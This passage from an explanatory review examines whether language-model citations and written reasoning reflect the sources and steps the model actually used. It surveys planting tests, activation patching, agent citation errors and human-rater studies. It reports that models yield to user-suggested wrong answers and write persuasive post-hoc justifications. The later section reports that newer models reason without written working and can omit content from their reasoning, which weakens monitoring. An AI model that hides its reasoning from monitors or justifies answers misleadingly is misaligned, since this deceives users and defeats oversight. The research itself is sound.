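|---|---|---|---|---|
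| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 0 | 84.1 | 100 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 0 | 78.9 | 100 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 0 | 82.0 | 100 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 0 | 89.6 | 100 |

The researchers had chosen these passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate without planting was 100%. Planting lowered it to between 79% and 90%. Without the control, those rates would look like evidence that the model cites almost anything containing its own words. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had copied, the attributable rates were 10.6% to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues also counted citations for the copied statement, so this mistake doesn't explain their 55%.

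Their decision to count only the reruns in which the copied statement reappeared may have raised their rates, though. Khan and Bhuyan found that the four words they would have planted came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when they planted nothing, because the model had written them before. Khan and Bhuyan therefore counted every case. The two studies also used different models and citation procedures, so the gap between 57% and 14% has no single explanation.

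The zero control compares planted words with no edit, so it can't show whether four unrelated words would also have moved the citation. A further version of the test suggests they wouldn't. When the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted no words in it, the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases. But that passage was off topic, and the models might cite a relevant one more readily.

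### Does training a model to search make it cite better?

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on whether a citation identified the passage a statement came from.

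These are the attributable rates for words planted in an uncited passage, in percent:

| Dataset | Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent was detectably better than Qwen. R-Search was worse on RAGTruth by 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.8. It was also higher on the other three datasets, but those differences could be due to chance.

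The study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about seven points or more, so it could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 10%, which would be a useful improvement. The rates also vary more between datasets than between models. RAGTruth consists of web text, while the other three datasets come from Wikipedia, but its answers are also longer, so the researchers couldn't tell which difference mattered.

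The researchers turned off the agents' search so that every model had the same evidence. This made the comparison fair but put the agents in an unfamiliar situation. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results therefore don't show how the agents cite when they choose their own sources.

### What does a moved citation mean?

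After planting, the altered passage contains the words of the claim, and the prompt restricted the model to answering from the numbered passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may therefore have cited that passage because it was following the prompt. They haven't checked by hand how often this happened.

In the Heath Ledger case, passage 4 now ended with the incomplete sentence "Heath Ledger plays the", after a plot summary about the Joker. Those words point to the right answer, and the model may have used them in the second run. If it did, the new citation would be faithful, even though passage 1 was much better evidence.

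The second run also can't show that the first citation was unfaithful. The model may have read Ledger's name in passage 1, cited passage 1, and then behaved differently when the prompt changed. Another model could answer every question from memory, always cite the most suitable article, and never cite a passage because of the planted words. The planting rate measures how easily copied words attract a citation, and it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of unfaithful citations.

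Even a text's layout can affect whether a model cites it. *CITECHOICE* (2026) describes an experiment on 113 texts in which researchers turned prose into a bulleted list without adding, removing or reordering a word. They estimated that this raised the citation rate by 6.7 percentage points. The list is no better as evidence than the same words in a paragraph, but it may be easier for a model to use, so the text could also have had more influence on the answer.

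### Changing the fact instead of copying the words

Abbas and colleagues test more directly where an answer comes from by changing a number, usually a date, everywhere it appears in the passages. In one case they changed 1977, the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three passages, none of which now contained that year. In another case they changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated this wrong date from the passages, with citations.

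The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, kept the original value in 1.2% of claims, and the largest one tested, with 14 billion, did so in 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 15.7%. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters gave a citation for 89% to 100% of these claims from memory and for 93% to 98% of the claims that followed the passages, so the presence of a citation is almost no help in telling the two kinds of claim apart.

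The rates depend on how believable the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2% at the usual 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence, which can be good judgement.

Low rates also don't show that the other citations were faithful. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims. It followed the altered passage for 191 of these, but with the original passages, the answer could have come from either the passages or the model's memory.

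Abbas and colleagues tested an automatic citation checker, a standard model that estimates whether a text supports a claim. It did no better than guessing at telling claims from memory apart from claims based on the cited source. The tendency to cite passages that agree with the answer can't fully explain this result. The altered passages no longer contained the disputed number, so the checker must also have missed plain contradictions.

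### Rewarding citations that affect the answer

Chuang and colleagues choose better citations by testing the effect of removing text. Their SelfCite reward adds a necessity score, which is high when a statement is unlikely without the cited sentences, to a sufficiency score, which is high when the statement is likely given only those sentences.

The simplest way to use the reward is to let the model write a statement, generate ten possible citations for it, and keep the one with the highest reward. In one example, the statement summarized a government report on privacy law. The model first cited sentences 303, 305 and 306, for a reward of 0.547. Another candidate, which replaced the irrelevant sentence 305 with the necessary sentence 302, had a reward of 0.578, so the system chose it.

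On LongBench-Cite, a set of five tasks with long documents, this raised the citation F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 73.8 to 77.5. F1 here combines whether the citations fully support each statement with whether every cited passage is relevant. Training the model to prefer the improved citations to its original ones gave 77.9 without generating ten candidates. Combining the two methods gave 79.1. The trained model's answer accuracy barely changed.

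The improved citations tended to be longer, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. On HotpotQA, training without a correction lowered F1 from 64.1 to 60.5 and nearly doubled the length of the citations. The researchers then added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both versions were equally long. With this correction, F1 rose to 71.5.

GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements, so these gains show that the citations became more correct, but not how often the model had used the cited text.

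Abbas and colleagues tried versions of both scores on their altered passages. They measured how often each score correctly ranked a claim from memory against a claim from the passages, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Across six models, necessity averaged 0.59 and sufficiency 0.67. The best methods reached 0.79 by measuring how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed number. Even these methods mostly detected whether the model had already learned the fact rather than whether it used that knowledge.

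SelfCite always chooses the citation after the model has written the statement. A citation added afterwards can still accurately record which source the model used, if the method that adds it tests what the statement depended on. Wallat and colleagues therefore seem too strict in considering citations from a separate later step unfaithful by design. SelfCite attempts such a test, although its scores are weak evidence of source use when the model could have answered from memory.

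### Looking inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* examines which parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct determine whether it adds a citation. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a document that contained an unrelated fact in a similar sentence. They measured how strongly the model favored an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop after its answer.

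To find the parts responsible, they used activation patching, which copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other. The effect of each copy is:

score = (patched preference − preference with the unrelated document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the unrelated document)

Suppose the preference for a citation is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one set of values into the second run raises the preference from −2 to 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the copy restored half of the difference.

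One of the strongest effects came from the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but the model's internal values for that word depended on whether the document had also mentioned Uganda. Copying those values between runs was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Many other parts contributed, mainly in the middle layers. Disrupting one of them removed over 60% of the preference for citing, but no single part could restore it.

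The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. This suggests that whether the model cites a source may depend on a name-matching process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. But the researchers didn't map how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate.

Adjusting the relevant parts gave some control over the model's citations. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a smaller set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. Making a model cite the right source is evidently much harder than making it cite at all, since strengthening the same parts on HotpotQA, where the model had to cite exactly the right documents, raised its success rate only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

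Name matching would be consistent with the Heath Ledger result, but the two experiments differ. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, the model had only one document to cite and matched a name in it with one in the question. Khan and Bhuyan copied words from the answer and gave the model five passages to choose from.

*FACTUM* (2026) reports that strong activity in the feed-forward layers, the part of the model associated with stored knowledge, goes with correct citations. Earlier work had attributed unsupported statements mainly to too much reliance on memory, but this finding is a reason not to treat signs of memory as signs of a bad citation. A model that has stored a fact may be better at identifying a passage that supports it, which would make the citation more likely to be correct whether or not the model used the passage to produce the answer.

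### Citations in research agents

Research agents search the web many times and write long reports, which gives them many more chances to lose track of a source. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a relevant web page. But the linked text supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

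The share of supported claims fell as the models searched more. When the limit on tool uses rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the failures may be due to the study's method, which applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may have been intended for only some of them.

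Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three systems made of several agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. For each faulty sentence in the report, a language model acting as judge goes through these checks:

1. Does the orchestrator's input support the sentence? If not, the orchestrator made it up.
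2. Is there still enough support after removing input that has no citation? If not, the orchestrator relied on uncited material.
3. Does the sentence have a citation, and do its citations cover the supporting input? If not, the orchestrator dropped something.
4. If the sentence passes every check, the judge repeats them on the agent that wrote the supporting input.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, and the rest were made-up content. Yet only 31% of its sampled sentences contained an error, compared with 71% of the researcher agents' sentences. Much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report, so checking each agent separately would have wrongly suggested that they introduced most of the report's errors.

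Hirsch and colleagues tried giving the orchestrator original extracts instead of the researchers' notes and, separately, telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of claims with adequate citations from about 64.5% to just under 70%. With only 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points on each figure, chance could account for much of that gain. The judge also makes mistakes; it matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences.

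Tracing shows where a sentence lost its support, which is useful for repairs, but it doesn't show what caused the sentence. The orchestrator may take a fact from memory even when its input contains that fact, and the judge would find nothing wrong.

Removing a source tests whether it affected the answer, and the results can differ from the citations. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the two articles that people had marked as evidence. Removing one of those articles had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. Some of the seven may therefore have affected only the citations.

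### What would a strict pipeline add?

Asking an agent for its evidence before its answer doesn't make it a pipeline. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested agents that explore a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other items with links between them. Their "evidence-first" agent had to submit its citations and have them checked before it could answer. The researchers then changed the graph and ran each agent again on 25 questions that the language model couldn't answer from memory. Accuracies are in percent:

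| What the agent could explore | Standard agent | Evidence-first agent |
|---|---|---|
| The whole graph | 76 | 80 |
| Everything except what it had cited | 36 | 32 |
| Everything except a random selection of the same size | 84 | 76 |
| Only what it had cited | 68 | 28 |

The cited items mattered, because removing them lowered accuracy far more than removing random ones. But the evidence-first agent got only 28% right with its citations alone. Some of that drop may come from the difficulty of searching a graph with most of its links missing. When the researchers kept the whole graph but hid the texts of uncited items, accuracy was 60%. The agent had also explored the graph before submitting its citations, and nothing prevented it from using what it had seen.

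A strict pipeline would have given the answering stage only the cited items, so a shortage of evidence would have shown up in the original answers. In all the systems above, someone has to run a further test to find out what the model used, and each test answers a different question. For the Heath Ledger answer, they would work like this:

| Method | What the tester does | What the result can show |
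|---|---|---|
| Planting | Copies words from the answer into passage 4 | Whether those words attract the citation |
| Changing the fact | Replaces Ledger's name in every passage | Whether the answer follows the passages when they contradict memory |
| SelfCite's scores | Removes passage 1, then keeps only passage 1 | How much passage 1 affects the answer's probability |
| Activation patching | Copies internal values between two runs | Which parts of the model affect the decision to cite |
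| Tracing | Compares the answer with the text the model received | Whether the answer has support there |

Planting and patching test what causes the citation, while changing the fact and SelfCite's scores test what causes the answer. Tracing doesn't test a cause. A citation is faithful only if the two causes are connected, and none of these methods shows this for a single answer when the model could also have answered without the source.

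If a pipeline selects only passage 1, passage 4 can't have supplied the reader's answer. Words planted in passage 4 could still mislead the selector, but anyone checking the answer could then see that the reader's only evidence was a cartoon plot ending in "Heath Ledger plays the".

The reader model might still rely on its training to answer who played the Joker. This is easier to test for in a pipeline, where the tester has to change the name only in the selected text, than with an ordinary model, where the tester has to find every copy in every passage and title.

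## Does the same test work for reasoning that a model writes itself?

A selector that copies sentences can pass on only what the text contains, but a model that writes its own rationale can also state the answer outright. If its rationale about who revived Eshmun ends with "so the answer is Astarte", any reader will give that answer, however the model reached it. The model can also add facts, true or made up, that the source doesn't contain. It can leave out what the question already supplies, as people do when they give reasons, and the rationale may then make little sense by itself.

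### Reasons without the question

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, built free-text pipelines for two tasks. In SNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In CommonsenseQA, it answers multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A person gave this reason for the right answer: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

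This question comes with no passage, so the question itself is all a pipeline can withhold from its reader. Wiegreffe and colleagues withheld it, giving their reader only the reason and the answer choices, or just the reason on SNLI. This is stricter than the extractive pipelines described so far, whose readers always receive the question.

The researchers trained versions of T5, a small language model, on human-written reasons and used them for every model. They compared the pipeline with a joint model that writes an answer and then a reason. The table gives accuracies in percent. The figures for a pipeline whose reader also sees the question are derived from the researchers' measure of how much each kind of reason helps.

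| What produces the answer | SNLI | CommonsenseQA, 3 choices | CommonsenseQA, 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| End-to-end model, no reason | 91.0 | 69.2 | 61.8 |
| Joint model, answer and reason | 90.8 | 64.8 | 55.6 |
| Pipeline, reader sees only the reason | 89.1 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Pipeline, reader also sees the question | 89.3 | 57.1 | 49.0 |
| Human-written reason only | 97.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 |
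| Human-written reason and question | 98.7 | 90.4 | 80.8 |

The pipeline loses little on SNLI, but it scores 10 to 11 points below the joint model on CommonsenseQA. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that such pipelines are poorly suited to reasoning tasks, and they give two main arguments.

A written reason often isn't enough to determine the answer without the question. Even with human-written reasons, hiding the question lowers accuracy by 5.6 points on one version of CommonsenseQA and 12.2 on the other. On SNLI, accuracy drops by only about one point, probably because the people who wrote those reasons were told to make them self-contained.

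They also argue that a model can't sensibly explain an answer before it has one. The stage that writes the reason must work out an answer implicitly, although it is never trained on the correct answers. When the researchers gave the same reader the joint model's reasons instead, the reader's accuracy on the three-choice questions rose from 53.5% to 62.0%.

Poor reasons seem to have hurt performance more than the missing question did. Giving the question back to the pipeline's reader recovers less than four points on either version. That reader also scores 12 to 13 points lower than a model given the question but no reason. It was trained on human-written reasons, which are nearly always right, so it probably relied too heavily on the generated ones.

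The human-written reasons also have a problem, which is that their wording can reveal the verdict. On SNLI, a reader gets more answers right from these reasons than from the original sentences, because the people who wrote the reasons knew the verdict. One reason reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", and "does not imply" points to the verdict "neutral". A reader can learn to link such phrases to verdicts without following the argument.

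The joint model is more accurate, but it writes its answer first, so the words of its reason can't have influenced that answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the two are at least connected inside the model. They added random noise to the model's representation of the input and found that answers and reasons broke down at about the same noise level. On the hamburger question, the reason became "a hamburger is a hamburger" just as the answer stopped making sense. Hiding the words that mattered most for the answer also damaged the reasons more than hiding random words did. The researchers call these checks necessary, which is about right, because enough noise would ruin any two outputs of the same model, so breaking down together doesn't by itself show that the answer and reason are connected.

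### Reasoning one step at a time

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, kept the bottleneck and moved it inside the reasoning. Their system at DeepMind works on questions that come with a list of statements. One question asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and the system answers it like this:

1. A selection model reads the question and the statements, and chooses two: a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, and airports have runways for airplanes.
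2. An inference model sees only those two statements and concludes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. The system adds this conclusion to the list.
3. The selection model chooses the new conclusion and a statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion. The inference model concludes that more runways mean less congestion.
4. A third model, the halter, checks after each step whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. Once it is, the halter sees that conclusion and the answer choices, without the question, and picks the closest match: "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

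The selection model picks statements by number and the system copies in their text, so the selection model can't add a fact of its own. The inference model never sees the question, so it can't tailor its inferences to an answer. The researchers trained each model separately and never rewarded the whole system for right answers, which removes one reason a code might develop between the models.

On ProofWriter, a set of true-or-false logic problems, the system got 88.1% right. A model of the same size that wrote a proof and then an answer got 65.4%, and one that adapted an earlier proof-writing method got 53.5%. Most of this advantage remained without the bottleneck. When a single model wrote the whole proof but the system kept the halter and a search for the best proof, accuracy was 85.4%. On science questions with distracting statements, that version was slightly more accurate than the full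 system (76.2% compared with 72.9%), but it made up facts in 40% of its proofs, while the full system did so in almost none.

The researchers also replaced the statements for a science question with those for another question. Their system, without the search, then got 9.4% right, and the two comparison models got 30.0% and 23.0%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because guessing among four choices would give 25%, and only the full system could answer "Unknown".

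A test on the logic problems is more convincing. The researchers removed the facts and left only the general rules, which made a valid proof impossible. The model that wrote a proof and then an answer lost only 4.3 points, so its answers hardly depended on the facts its proofs were supposed to use. The step-by-step system lost 48.8 points, mostly because it declined to answer.

The selection model still reads the question and all the statements, so it can choose an answer before it selects any of them, as the selectors in extractive pipelines can. The design does add a visible chain from those statements to the answer, which a person can check one link at a time.

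### Cutting the reasoning short

Most language models reason without such barriers. They write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, and then answer with access to both the question and the steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the steps to test whether they affect the answer.

In one problem, 30% of the people in an invented country own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 7.2%, and writes that the correct choice is D. A reader who receives all of this can copy the letter. Lanham and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model answers D before the multiplication, the remaining steps didn't change its answer.

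In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one step, and the original model continued from there. With 20% in place of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%. (The original 7.2% was in fact slightly closer.)

The researchers ran both tests on a 175-billion-parameter model. These are the results for five of their eight tasks. The first two columns of figures show the approximate percentage of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

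| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 12 | 23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

On the easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer regardless of changes to its reasoning. On the algebra problems, its answers depended heavily on the reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers without improving overall accuracy, so comparing accuracies would miss its influence.

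Two further tests checked whether the model was using the text in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots didn't raise accuracy above answering directly, so extra computing time alone couldn't explain the benefit. In the other test, a second model reworded the opening steps without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the useful information wasn't in the phrasing. But rewording would not remove a signal carried by the choice of facts, because a good paraphrase keeps the facts.

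The answers also depended less on the reasoning as models grew. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models relied less on the written steps, and all models relied less on them when the sums were easier. The most likely explanation is that a model that can answer directly doesn't need the steps.

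An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning misdescribes how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model can settle on its answer first and still describe accurately how it got there. In the mistake test, the model might also correct the error in a later step, which would require using the text carefully.

### Answering sub-questions separately

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a companion study at Anthropic, applied these tests to another kind of bottleneck. In this study, a model splits a question into simpler ones. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed. In the "factored" version, the model answers each sub-question in a fresh context, without the original question. In the final step, it receives the original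 question along with the sub-questions and their answers (1996 and 2004), and concludes that The Shins formed first.

The comparison covered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. In the middle column, the model also writes and answers sub-questions, but in one context.

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
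| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by a mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Points lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The model got 79.7% right with the same solved examples in its prompt but no written reasoning. Separate contexts therefore kept only about a third of the accuracy that ordinary reasoning had added. Some of the loss occurred because the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, just as "the grieving goddess" makes no sense without a name.

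Most of the improvement on the mistake test came from writing sub-questions, since the rate tripled even when the model answered them all in one context. Answering them in separate contexts mattered more when the user suggested a wrong answer. With an ordinary chain of thought, the suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 points, even though the written reasoning never mentioned it. A model asked only when The Shins formed can't adjust its reply to suit the user. The suggestion still lowered accuracy by 9.2 points in the factored version, presumably because the model saw it at the final step and could ignore the sub-answers.

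The tests rank the methods differently. Answering sub-questions in one context is more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought by the mistake test, but less faithful by the suggestion test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues average several measures into an overall score, but the last row is more relevant to a user who mainly worries about flattery.

These results come from older models. One was of the Claude 1.3 generation, and Creswell and Shanahan's system used models with seven billion parameters. The loss in accuracy could be quite different today.

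### Scoring only the right answers

Some researchers measure faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. This changes which questions the result describes, though it seems reasonable because a wrong answer may have many causes. Pan and Pan (2026) calculate the effect in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*.

Let *C* be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly and 0 otherwise. The tester then changes one intermediate value in the problem, and *A* is 1 if the model gives the new correct answer. The score for correct answers only exceeds the score for all answers by

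gap = Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1)

The covariance in the numerator is positive when the two successes tend to occur on the same problems. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard problems. The model gets 90% of the easy ones right and responds properly to 80% of the changes to them, compared with 30% and 40% for the hard ones. Over all 100 problems, the model responds properly 60% of the time. Of the 60 it got right, 45 are easy and 15 are hard, so the score among those is (45 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.4) / 60 = 70%. The score is higher because the filter has removed most of the hard problems, not because the model has become more faithful.

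On 1,000 arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 scored 50.7% over all problems and 58.1% over those it had got right, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the 1.6 and 2.4 point gaps could be due to chance. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the cause of the rest has not been established.

The edited problem was a separate prompt, so the test didn't alter reasoning that the model had already written. A model could fail the test through a simple arithmetic error. The scores therefore partly measure skill, and some positive gap is unsurprising. But the formula holds for any test with two yes-or-no outcomes, including Lanham and colleagues' tests.

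Pan and Pan also looked at how 18 papers chose their cases. Some analyses used only correct answers. A study by Tutek and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. That filter matters for studies of agreement because it favours questions for which the model may not have needed its reasoning. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case where possible and otherwise stating which cases the score covers. Scoring every case is often difficult with ordinary text, because nobody can calculate what the answer should become after an edit.

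### Models that need less written reasoning

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, including the need to write reasoning down. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was problems estimated to take about six minutes.

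Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the same ability on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and that time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, going from six minutes to 40 would take almost three years. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions. Still, it is consistent with the remark by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

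The trend will probably continue. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that predict text better after initial training also reason better without writing out their reasoning. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write.

This changes what agreement can show. If a reader reaches the model's answer from its written reasoning alone, the reasoning was sufficient, but the model may not have needed it. For a set of questions, the two accuracies give a minimum:

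share of questions that needed the reasoning ≥ accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without

"Needed" here means that the model was right with the reasoning and wrong without it. In Lanham and colleagues' results, the model needed the reasoning for at least 15% of the algebra problems, which is over a third of those it got right. For the easy science questions, the minimum is zero.

Two hypothetical models both answer 95% of questions correctly with reasoning. Without it, the older model gets 40% right and the newer one 90%. A reader who answers from each model's reasoning might agree with both models equally often. But the older model needed its reasoning for at least 55% of the questions, and the newer one perhaps for only 5%. A high agreement rate from a current model would therefore be weaker evidence that the model needed its reasoning than the same rate from a 2023 model on the same questions.

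The newer model may still have used its reasoning on the other questions, just as a reader that remembers a fact may still take it from the text. Altering the steps can show that the text affects the model, but not whether the model needed the original text. Changing names in a passage has the same limitation. A more capable model is also better at ignoring or correcting the altered steps.

The test is more informative on harder questions. If a model almost never solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, but often solves it when it does, the text must contribute to the answer. According to 凤凰网, AISI likewise thinks monitoring remains useful when misbehaviour would require long reasoning.

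Even then, the text may contain the necessary working but leave out something else that influenced the answer. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

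## Does seeing the evidence help people judge the answer?

Whether evidence helps people judge an answer is a separate question from whether it is faithful, and answering it requires experiments with people. A rationale can show exactly where an answer came from and still be of no use to the reader. Someone may also catch a mistake using only a sentence that a search tool found after the model had answered.

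### Highlighting the honest student's evidence

Eisenstein and colleagues asked raters to judge whether a system's answers to 470 QuoRef questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of raters saw the plain passage, a second saw it with the honest student's rationale highlighted, and a third saw the highlighting and the bracketed names. They collected 18 ratings per question in each condition.

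Raters answered questions in sets of five, and their median time without a rationale was 322 seconds per set. Highlighting saved 21.2 seconds per set (about four per question), and highlighting with brackets saved 36.2 (about seven per question). Both also made raters slightly more accurate, by 0.24 in log-odds for highlighting alone and 0.16 with brackets. If raters judged 80% of the answers correctly without help, they would judge about 84% correctly with highlighting alone and 82% with brackets. The differences between the two methods in speed and accuracy could be due to chance.

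The savings may have been small partly because every rater had the whole passage. QuoRef passages average 492 tokens and the rationales 62, so a rater who read only the rationale would have had far less to read. The study therefore tested the rationale as a guide to the relevant part of the passage, which is probably how a careful person would use it.

The researchers included only questions on which the end-to-end model and both versions of the pipeline gave the same answer. This made the comparison fair, because every group judged the same answers, but it excluded at least 42.5% of QuoRef questions, the share on which the version without brackets disagrees with the end-to-end model. On those questions, the rationale is most likely to be inadequate and a user most needs a warning.

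Errors were also much more common in the study than they would be in real use, since the systems are usually right when they agree. People who rarely see an error may check less carefully. Finally, all the highlighting shown had played a part in the answer, so the study can't show that faithful highlights help more than unfaithful ones.

### Shorter citations are faster to check

Slobodkin and colleagues compared their system, which chooses passages before it writes, with ALCE, a method that writes and cites at the same time. Both used Gemini, but ALCE cites whole documents. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk checked whether the citations fully supported each sentence:

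| Task and system | Checking time (seconds) | Cited text per sentence (tokens) | Sentences with full support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ALCE | 47 | 844 | 89.3 |
| Summaries, passages first | 22 | 75 | 79.9 |
| Long answers, ALCE | 59 | 2,153 | 87.6 |
| Long answers, passages first | 35 | 48 | 94.4 |

Checking time fell by 53% for summaries and 41% for long answers. But a fifth of the summary sentences lacked full support in the cited passages, and the timings don't show how long it would take to find the missing support in the document.

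The time saved almost certainly comes from the citations being short rather than from choosing the evidence before writing the answer. A system that wrote the answer first and then found equally short citations would probably save just as much time. The study also had no planted errors, so it can't show whether the faster checks caught as many mistakes.

### Evidence that informs and explanations that persuade

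In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each to questions about science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers planted errors, so about 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person could check the answers against the full article, three paragraphs that a search tool had matched to the answer, or a language model's explanation.

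The researchers report people's overall accuracy and how often they accepted an answer. Together with the 30% error rate, these figures determine how many of the wrong answers people accepted:

share of wrong answers accepted = (0.30 − accuracy + acceptance rate) / 0.60

The last two columns below come from this calculation and are approximate:

| What people could check | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
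|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 91 | 26 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 84 | 19 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 98 | 60 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. The researchers had asked the model to justify whatever answer it was given, so most of the explanations were post-rationalizations, although the model sometimes argued against a wrong answer. The researchers also told participants that a different AI would check each answer, which may have made the explanations more convincing.

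The search tool also started from the answer, so its paragraphs were no more faithful than the explanations. They still helped people catch errors. If the answer is "Alberta, Canada" and none of the paragraphs mention Alberta, there is little reason to accept it. But people also rejected more right answers with the paragraphs than with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest this may have happened when the paragraphs didn't contain enough information to check the answer.

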